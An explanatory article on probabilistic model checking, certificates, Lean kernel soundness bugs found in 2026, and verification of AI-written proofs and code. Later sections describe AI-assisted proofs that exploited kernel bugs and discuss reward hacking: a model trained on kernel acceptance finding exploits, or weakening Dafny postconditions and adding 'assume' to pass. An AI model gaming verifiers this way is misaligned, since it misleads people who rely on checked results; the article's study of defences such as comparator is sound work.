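Wireless networks lose messages and memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so no sound proof can show that such a system never fails. Engineers can still claim that failure is unlikely, for example that the probability of a collision within an hour is at most p. Many safety standards set the highest acceptable probability or rate of failure for each level of risk. The value of p can come from a calculation, a simulation or records of the real system, and it means something different in each case.

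### A message that may never arrive

A Markov chain is a system model in which each step has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. Suppose a phone is trying to send a message, and each attempt can end in three ways:

```
trying → delivered    0.7
trying → trying       0.2    (the phone will try again)
trying → abandoned    0.1
```

"Delivered" and "abandoned" are final. Let x be the probability that the message eventually arrives. It arrives at the first attempt with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 the phone is back where it started, and the chance of delivery is x again. So:

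```
x = 0.7 + 0.2·x      →      0.8·x = 0.7      →      x = 0.875
```

This covers any number of retries. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, states such requirements by adding a probability to a temporal formula:

```
P≥0.85 [ ◇ delivered ]        the message eventually arrives with probability at least 0.85
P≥0.85 [ ◇≤2 delivered ]      it arrives within two attempts with probability at least 0.85
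```

The first formula is true here. The second is false, because two attempts succeed with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84.

Suppose the phone can also use a slower channel, where an attempt delivers the message with probability 0.6, leads to a retry with probability 0.38 and ends in abandonment with probability 0.02. A model with both choices and probabilities is a Markov decision process. A rule for making the choices is a policy, and once the policy is fixed, the model is a Markov chain again. Always using the first channel delivers the message with probability 0.875, and always using the slower one does so with probability 0.6/0.62, or about 0.968. Every other policy gives a probability between these two. But if the phone has only two attempts, the best policy is to use the slower channel first and then the faster one, which gives 0.866.

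The choices may also represent things the designer does not control, such as the order in which processes run or an attacker's moves. The guarantee is then the result under the worst policy, which is 0.875 here.

### What PRISM and Storm compute

PRISM and Storm are the best-known probabilistic model checkers. They build a model's states from a short description, set up an equation like the one above for each state, and solve the equations together. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game with about 22,500 states. The tools can compute the highest or lowest probability of an event over all policies, the expected time or cost, and a policy that achieves the best result. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with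 more than 10^10 states. In another case, a model checker exposed a flaw in an earlier reliability analysis of a fault-tolerant circuit.

The tools usually solve the equations by repeated substitution. Starting from x = 0, the message example gives 0.7, then 0.84, 0.868 and 0.8736, approaching 0.875. Stopping when the value hardly changes can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 10^-7, ends in abandonment with probability 10^-7, and otherwise leads to a retry. The message arrives half the time, but the first substitution changes x by only 10^-7, so a tool that stops at changes below one in a million would return a probability of almost zero. A safer method also works downwards from x = 1 and stops only when the two values are close together.

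Rounding errors remain, so Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, made Storm produce a certificate with each answer. To show that the phone abandons the message with probability at most 0.13, it is enough to check one inequality:

```
0.1 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.126 ≤ 0.13
```

The bound holds for zero attempts, and this inequality shows that if it holds for n attempts, it also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for any number of attempts, and nobody needs to trust the program that proposed 0.13. Chatterjee's team could confirm Storm's results with a checker verified in Isabelle, and Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Storm's standard method produced many invalid certificates when it used ordinary rounding.

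None of this shows that 0.7 is the right probability for a real network. If engineers know only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, they can give Storm the whole range. With the probability of abandonment still at 0.1, the probability of eventual delivery is between 0.857 and 0.875.

### Sampling runs instead of solving the model

Statistical model checking simulates many runs and counts how often the property holds. It needs little memory, because it never stores the full set of states. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs N:

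```
N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

Here ε is the error we can tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states. Cutting δ fiftyfold, to 0.001, only about doubles the runs needed, to 38,005, but halving ε quadruples them.

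Hoeffding's bound is safe but requires more runs than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, note that the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. They also found that many tools give no such guarantee. Of ten tools that let users choose the precision in advance, only two used a sound method by default. Several keep sampling until the error bars are narrow enough, which favors samples that happen to look precise. In the simplest version, if the first few runs all succeed, the error bars have zero width and the sampling stops.

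Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities because one rare outcome can dominate an average. In a test by Budde's team, an outcome with a very large value occurred about once in 1,000 runs. After 500 runs, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because 500 runs miss such an outcome about 61% of the time.

Simulation also needs a rule for making choices. If the phone picks a channel at random for each attempt, the estimate will approach 0.915. This estimate does not measure the probability under the worst policy, so simulating random choices cannot replace the worst-case calculation when an attacker makes the choices.

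### When no failure has occurred

If each of N independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. N trials without a failure therefore support the claim that p ≤ 3/N with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three". Supporting a bound of 1% at this confidence takes 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a bound of 10^-9 takes about 3 billion.

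Critical aircraft systems must have a failure probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. One machine would take about 3.4 million years to complete three billion such flights. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a single failure would take an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, to appear. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

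They also considered models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly its failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For six experimental programs, such a model predicted that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

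### Simulating rare failures

In a simulation, we can make rare failures more common and correct the estimate afterwards. Suppose three computers each fail during a flight with probability 0.001, independently, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail. The probability of losing the aircraft is 10^-9, so ordinary simulation would almost never show a loss.

Importance sampling changes the probabilities and gives each run a weight to compensate. If we raise each computer's failure probability to 0.5, all three fail in about one run in eight. Each such run gets the weight (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^-9, which is how much less likely it was under the original probabilities. The average over all runs is therefore:

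```
1/8 × 8 × 10^-9 = 10^-9
```

A thousand runs give this result with a typical error of about 8%. But if the new probabilities make one route to failure common and another even rarer than before, the estimate may look precise while missing most of the probability of failure.

Splitting does not change the probabilities but divides the route to failure into stages. Suppose a queue overflows only after passing through nine levels, and it reaches each level from the one before with probability 0.1. The simulator saves the states in which runs reach the first level, starts many new runs from them, and repeats this at every level. Multiplying the nine success rates gives an overflow probability of 10^-9. With 10,000 runs at each level, the typical error is about 9% if the chance of moving up is the same from every saved state. Splitting works badly when a failure happens in one jump, because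 there are no intermediate stages to save.

Both techniques estimate a probability in the model, and the result for the three computers assumed that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept that assumption for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, but not for design errors. Three copies of a faulty program fail on the same input, and even separately written versions can fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

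Tests may not reveal that two versions fail together more often than independence predicts. If each version fails about once in 10^5 hours, independence predicts a simultaneous failure roughly once in 10^10 hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably show no simultaneous failures. Engineers therefore often calculate the probability of physical failure only, and try to prove that the design contains no errors.

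### Certificates for infinitely many states

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so a realistic model of it has infinitely many states and nobody can write an equation for each one. Instead, we can look for a function V that gives every state a danger score of zero or more and satisfies two conditions:

```
V(s) ≥ 1                             in every unsafe state s
average of V after one step ≤ V(s)   in every other state s
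```

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is at most V(s). If each run stops when it becomes unsafe, the average score never rises above its starting value, V(s). When a fraction q of the runs have become unsafe, they alone contribute at least q to the average, so q can't exceed V(s). Mathematicians call the sequence of scores a supermartingale, and control engineers call V a stochastic barrier function. Without randomness, a barrier function is an invariant. The score starts below a threshold, no step takes it across, and every unsafe state scores above it.

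Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate such certificates with a gambler who wins a coin with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and stops at zero. If we treat zero as the unsafe state, V(x) = (49/51)^x works for a gambler with x coins. It equals 1 at zero, and its average after one bet is:

```
0.51·(49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49·(49/51)^(x−1)  =  (49/51)^x · (0.49 + 0.51)  =  (49/51)^x
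```

One line of algebra covers every possible fortune and shows that a gambler with ten coins goes broke with probability at most 0.67, a bound that happens to be exact. To show that ruin is also fairly likely, Abate and colleagues add a second function that falls by at least 0.02 per bet on average. This proves that the gambler must eventually either go broke or reach 50 coins. Together, the two functions show that the probability of ruin is at least about 0.62.

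Finding V is the hard part, so researchers now train neural networks to propose it. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, apply this to control policies that are themselves neural networks. A policy must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region, with at least a required probability ρ. Their verifier checks three conditions:

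- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ).

The verifier checks points on a grid and covers the states between them using a limit on how fast the functions can change. Suppose no state is more than 0.005 from a grid point, and the quantity being checked changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The quantity at any state then differs by at most 0.025 from its value at the nearest grid point, so if the condition holds by more than 0.025 at every grid point, it holds at every state. If a point fails, the verifier either makes the grid finer there or returns the point as a counterexample for further training. A sound verifier will not accept a false bound however badly the network is trained, though bad training can waste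 time.

For ρ = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe region. Such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore trained the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and verified policies at this level. The number of grid points still limits the method. At 100 points per dimension, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with ten needs 10^20. When the search finds no certificate, the policy may be unsafe or the training may have failed.

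Reinforcement learning may produce candidate certificates as a by-product. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given suitable rewards and conditions, the function that predicts a policy's future reward can be turned into a certificate. In their experiments, the researchers calculated this function exactly for small models, so the results do not show how well a learned approximation would work.

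### Three claims that sound alike

All of these methods can end in a sentence such as "the message arrives with probability 0.87", but the evidence behind it can be quite different. The simulated and real results in this table are invented for illustration:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in the model: the probability is 0.875 | The equation for x | The model does not match the network |
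| Estimated from the model: 0.872 ± 0.01, with 95% confidence | 18,445 simulated messages | The model does not match the network, or the sample was unlucky |
| Estimated from the field: 0.83 ± 0.01, with 95% confidence | 18,445 real messages | The sample was unlucky or unrepresentative, or conditions have changed |

A supermartingale certificate belongs in the first row, even if a neural network proposed it. The 95% means that the sampling procedure gives an interval containing the true value at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is right, and simulating more messages cannot correct a wrong model. The field estimate can reveal a wrong model. Here it is 0.83, which is too far from 0.875 for chance to be a likely explanation, so an engineer should look for a mistake in the model.

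Engineers can also combine the two methods by using field data to find ranges that contain all of the model's probabilities with 95% confidence, then calculating the worst case over those ranges. If the rest of the model is right, the result holds with the same confidence. But a proved bound of 10^-9 is much less reassuring if there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong.

### When the inputs change

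Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out. A given input in a given state produces either a right or a wrong answer, and the failure rate depends on how often the environment supplies inputs that produce wrong answers. A failure rate estimated from field use therefore applies only while the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

Suppose someone measured the phone network at night. At busy times, an attempt might succeed with probability 0.5, lead to a retry with probability 0.3 and end in abandonment with probability 0.2, which would lower the chance of delivery from 0.875 to 0.714. Measuring more messages at night would make the night estimate more precise but would not correct it for busy times. Hoeffding's bound also assumes independent trials, so it doesn't hold when failures come in bursts. Thousands of messages sent during one bad hour may reveal little about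 other hours.

A failure probability estimated from random tests can become irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for exactly one 64-bit input. A random test finds that input with a probability of about 5 × 10^-20, so three billion such tests would almost certainly all pass. An attacker who discovers the input can make the program fail every time. A proof that covers all inputs holds no matter who chooses them. Where some randomness remains, engineers can represent the attacker's moves as choices in a Markov decision process. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that used this method to find the best sequences of requests for extracting a PIN from a security interface. A bound obtained this way covers only the moves included in the model.

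A running system can also check whether its model still fits. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) includes such monitoring among the goals of a research program at ARIA, a British government funding agency. Watching for the rare failure itself would be too slow. Even if its probability rose from 10^-9 to 10^-6 per trial, the first failure would take a million trials on average. Common events give an earlier warning. When the phone network becomes busy, first attempts fail 50% of the time instead of 30%. By Hoeffding's bound, 185 independent messages are enough to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence. Such a monitor gives no warning of an attack that needs only one input.

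## Who checks the proof

The checker used to certify Storm's answers was verified in Isabelle, so anyone who relies on those answers also relies on Isabelle. Proof assistants such as Isabelle are large programs that search for proofs, fill in missing details and translate notation, and they have bugs like any other software. Their designers limit the effect of these bugs by letting only one small part, the kernel, accept a proof. If the kernel is correct, a bug elsewhere may make a valid proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false statement.

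### Two ways to build a kernel

In the 1970s Robin Milner designed the programming language ML for a proof assistant called LCF. In LCF, a theorem is a special type of value that only the kernel's functions can create. Two such functions might be:

```
refl a                   returns the theorem  a = a
trans (a = b) (b = c)    returns the theorem  a = c
```

The inputs to `trans` must already be theorems, and the function reports an error if the middle terms differ. ML's type checker rejects any other code that tries to create a theorem. A proof-search program can therefore call these functions in any order, and every theorem it obtains follows from the kernel's rules. The system does not need to store the proof steps. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light use this design.

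Lean and Rocq instead write out the whole proof as a term, which is a piece of code for the kernel to check. One Lean proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as a function of that type. The function takes a proof h of A ∧ B, which is a pair, and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the halves in their original order, it would prove A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would reject it. Because a proof term is ordinary data, people can store it as a certificate and recheck it with a program that somebody else wrote.

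*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that neither design is automatically sound, because a mistake in the kernel's rules can let false theorems through in either.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

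Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported this. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, explains what went wrong.

Lean's data types can have parameters, such as "integers" in "list of integers". For some complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. The helper type omitted any parameter the original type never used, so the kernel never checked what had been put in that position. An ill-formed expression there was enough to derive `False`. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but users can also write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel.

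Nanoda did check that position, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. It failed to check a type name when a term extracted one field from a record. The official kernel ignored the expression in that position, so the expression could be anything, including one that exploited nanoda's bug, which is how one file got past both programs.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* gives this some support, since it describes another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had just found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

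### The dispute over stored proofs

Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, used the case to argue against proof terms (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic, 2026). Proof terms take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either.

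Paulson also objected that systems with proof terms put too much into the kernel. The Lean bug was in the code for nested data types, and several Rocq bugs involved recursive functions. Isabelle builds both features outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in their construction cannot produce a contradiction. He admitted that building them this way is tedious, that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that HOL Light and HOL4 have had fewer.

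De Moura defended proof terms because they let the kernel run as a separate process. When some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel, he replied that an attacker could still write a bad proof file directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad input from any source. An independent checker had also made the attack harder, because getting past both the kernel and the checker took two different bugs.

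Paulson's claim about independent checkers was soon out of date. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. The search went on, and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, a later set of release notes, describes three more ways to prove `False`:

- **A faulty memory of earlier answers.** The kernel's test for whether two terms are equal sometimes misses an equality. It might recognize a = b and b = c but not a = c. The kernel stored its successful answers in groups, so its answer about a and c depended on what it had tested before. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda caught both.
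- **A missing rejection.** When the kernel could not work out whether a term was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the term, and so skipped a later check. Nanoda accepted the false proof too.
- **A counter that wrapped round.** Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. Forcing this number past its limit corrupted the memory, much as overflow broke binary search. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

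Independent rechecking would therefore have stopped two of these three attacks. Paulson's argument about kernel size has held up better, and Lean's developers are working on simpler kernels.

A proof assistant can also have both a small kernel and independent rechecking. In an email exchange with Paulson about making Isabelle more trustworthy, Makarius, one of its developers, said he wanted an independently written proof checker and a second implementation of the underlying programming language. An LCF-style kernel relies entirely on that language to prevent other code from creating theorems, so the language must work correctly. Paulson added that proofs should be readable, so that both mathematicians and machines can inspect them.

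### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), "consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a set of mathematical objects for which all of those theorems are true. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

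This rules out programming mistakes like the ones found that summer, without making the checker slower. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It checks the library's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The proof makes three kinds of assumption:

- The set theory used for the model is consistent.
- The official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, was right to accept it.
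- The compiler, the runtime and the hardware run con-leche as written.

To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. A tool called Aeneas then helped prove that the Rust version, con-ron, is a refinement of con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof would have to get past two compilers and two runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug.

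A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug because it had copied the official kernel's method for handling the data types involved in the Collatz case. Its verification was under way in July but had not reached those data types. De Moura expected that trying to prove that part correct would have exposed the bug.

### What to ask when a proof is "checked in Lean"

Xena lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially if an AI wrote it.

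**Does the formal statement match the claim?** Lean cannot check this, as the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. The code may also prove less than the headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proves every paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

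It can be hard to check whether a large proof compiles. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. He also advises compiling Lean code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because compiling it can run arbitrary programs.

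A Lean proof may depend on more than the standard axioms, because its author can leave a gap with `sorry` or assume an extra axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof uses `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three axioms as harmless, and any others in the list need an explanation.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows why. For a certain input, the logical definition of a Lean function for cutting up text returned an empty string, while its compiled version returned the whole text. Ilunga combined the two to "prove" that an empty string was not empty, and derived Fermat's theorem from this contradiction. The editor displayed its usual marks of success. The proof relied on the compiled program's answer, which the kernel accepted without checking, so the fault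 was not a kernel bug. This reliance appeared as a fourth axiom in the list.

The command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, in case a proof exploits a bug in one of them. This protects against any bug that the kernels do not all share, provided they are up to date.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's pages, which AI models write. Every kernel accepted every file, but two files had stopped compiling under the latest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The axioms used by eight theorems had also changed, although nobody had edited the theorems, because the new version of Lean found a different proof of a basic fact they relied on. It therefore helps to record the Lean version along with a proof.

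A tool called comparator automates much of this. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts it. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in the trusted file means what people think it means.

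### Where the checking stops

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Verifying that kernel would take another proof, which would need another checker, and so on. If a proof counted only after its checker had been verified, no proof could ever count.

But a check can be good evidence without this. A fault in con-leche's consistency proof would cause harm only if a kernel bug had let it through and con-leche also accepted a false theorem. Another kernel can recheck the proof, and each new check removes some of the ways an error could go unnoticed. Rechecking would add little if the kernels had the same bugs, so it matters that lean4lean contained a bug copied from the official kernel.

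In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Most readers also rely on authority, but anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check or write a new kernel, and a human referee's judgment cannot be repeated in this way.

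In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system could also prove itself consistent.

This is why con-leche's proof has to assume that a set theory is consistent. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a standard set theory with extra axioms about very large sets is consistent. Lean therefore cannot prove this assumption unless its own logic is inconsistent. A stronger system could prove it, but people would then have to trust that system. In practice this is a small worry. Set theorists have worked with such axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, and the soundness bugs of 2026 were all mistakes in programs.

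### When an AI searches for a proof that passes

Someone making an honest attempt at a proof is very unlikely to hit one of these bugs. All three of the later ones needed input built to trigger them. But an AI rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof gets the same reward for an exploit as for a valid proof. If an exploit is easier to find, training may favor it.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether this kind of thing will happen. One of them, Max, argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its kernel bugs by looking for them. This is only a suspicion, but the Collatz file shows that an exploit can pass two checkers at once.

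The Lean Language Reference now classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with comparator. In July, however, the Collatz bug worked against comparator too, according to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, and adding nanoda helped only if nanoda was up to date. So when developers fix a kernel, users should recheck the AI-written proofs they already rely on. Stored proof terms make this easier, although de Moura reports that the external kernels cannot yet handle the largest AI-written libraries.

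The Collatz disproof also drew attention because its conclusion was surprising. A false proof that a program is secure would resemble thousands of valid ones, and people might never look for the bug it exploited.

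## Proofs written by AI

Until recently, most of the work in a proof was writing its invariants and lemmas by hand. seL4's first proof took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do much of this work in a loop with a checker. The model proposes code, an invariant or a proof step. The checker accepts it or returns an error, which the model uses to try again.

Suppose a model has to write a Dafny program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and this is its first attempt:

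```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: int)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it with an error about the postcondition. The loop stops once i is at least n, and the invariant does not rule out an i greater than n. With n = 3, for example, i = 5 and s = 15 satisfy the invariant and violate the postcondition. The model adds the line `invariant i <= n`, so i must equal n when the loop stops, and Dafny accepts the program.

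### When a model can be left to guess

A wrong guess at a proof only wastes some computing time if the checker rejects it. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) considered proof scripts one of the best uses for language models in *Prediction*: "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The same reasoning applies to the certificates for Storm's answers.

In the summer of 2026, false proofs got past both Lean's official proof checker (its kernel) and an independent checker. Kleppmann had thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and verified, but Lean's kernel had not been formally verified when he wrote. Even so, a kernel is a much smaller thing to trust than a language model, and several kernels can check the same proof.

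The model must also be prevented from changing what it has to prove. In the example above, it could have replaced the postcondition with `s == s`, or added an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a condition without proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for missing postconditions, trivially true postconditions and constructs that bypass the proof, and uses another language model to look for other kinds of cheating. It is safer for someone else to set the specification beforehand and compare it with the final version, as comparator does for Lean.

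### Benchmarks for verified code

Ordinary coding benchmarks run a model's program on a set of tests. Verified code generation, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) defines it, has three parts: the program, its specification and the proof. Some benchmarks require the model to write all three, while others supply the specification or even the program. DafnyBench, for example, removes the assertions and invariants from programs that people have already verified. The model has to restore enough of them for the proof to work, and according to *AxDafny* (2026), the model receives Dafny's errors after each attempt.

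The largest of these benchmarks, Vericoding, has 12,504 specifications. In results published in 2025, ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those tasks differed between languages, so in February 2026 *AlgoVeri* used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, solved 31 in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean.

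Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver to fill in routine steps, whereas in Lean the model has to find them itself. But a month later *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reported solving 48 of the same 77 tasks in Lean, using a system that searches for a proof interactively. That is more than Gemini had solved in Dafny, although the models differed as well as the languages. A Lean proof depends on a small kernel rather than on a large and complicated solver, as a Dafny proof does. If AI can write proofs without the solver's help, people no longer have to trust the solver to save labor.

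Most of these tasks are short textbook exercises. According to *AutoSpec* (2026), existing benchmarks do not systematically test agents on real software translated into a verification language by a rule-based program. Some use language models for the translation, which can change the code's meaning. *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark built from real libraries on GitHub. By autumn 2026, however, the best evidence about real software came from projects outside the benchmarks.

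### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The largest such project is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on October 22, presents the results. Its starting point was OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to a library:

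```
read the input into memory
call the library's parser on it
exit normally
```

The fuzzer reports any input that crashes this program. The input is arbitrary and the desired outcome is always the same, so the test already contains most of a specification. Changing "every input tried" to "every input" gives a theorem:

```
for every input x under 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on x, exits normally
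```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved in a few weeks that 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries exit normally on every input under 64 MB. A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Fuzzing could not cover all these inputs, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 of them. The researchers converted the tests automatically, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each library.

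The proofs total about 180 million lines. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4's first proof had about 27 lines for each line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer relative to the source code, even though crash freedom is a far weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4. Proofs this long would have taken a team far too much work to write by hand.

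The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof must cover every possible input, while fuzzing tries only some of them, which is also why a proof would have found the five bad entries in the Pentium's table.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

A proof about C source code has to assume that the compiler translates the code correctly, and it needs a mathematical description of C, which is complicated. A proof about the compiled program replaces both with a description of the processor's instructions, which works for programs in any language.

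Lean-zip, a version of the standard compression library zlib that was verified in Lean, shows what can go wrong when a program is verified at the source level. De Moura has used it as an example of verified software written by AI. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes how fuzzing lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The theorem was still true because it was about the program's logical definition. A proof about the compiled program would have had to include the runtime and would have failed at the overflow.

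Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V because its instruction set is small and simple, but they acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. The same source code may behave differently when compiled differently, because the C standard leaves some operations undefined. Runtime Verification, the company where Tolmach and Klaus work, found an example when it compared C code from the Linux kernel with a Rust rewrite. The C code multiplied an image's width, height and bits per pixel in 32-bit arithmetic, and the product could overflow. Linux's developers compile the kernel with a setting that defines the result of an overflow. Runtime Verification had compiled the extracted code without that setting, and the resulting program behaved differently.

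One way to close this gap is translation validation, which proves, each time the compiler runs, that its output matches its input. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses AI to do this for LLVM, one of the two compilers in which random testing had found so many bugs. Another way is to prove theorems about x86 programs directly.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

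The model describes a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. Real programs often run several threads and load their libraries when they start. The theorems do not cover faults caused by multiple threads, by loading libraries at startup or by misbehaving hardware. They also cover only the parts of a library that a fuzz test can reach.

Most files fit well within the 64 MB limit, but the theorem doesn't rule out bugs that only larger inputs trigger. Suppose a program reads an array from its input and searches it with the faulty binary search from Java's library. The search fails only on arrays of about a billion elements, which take up at least a gigabyte, so the no-crash theorem would be true of this program despite the bug.

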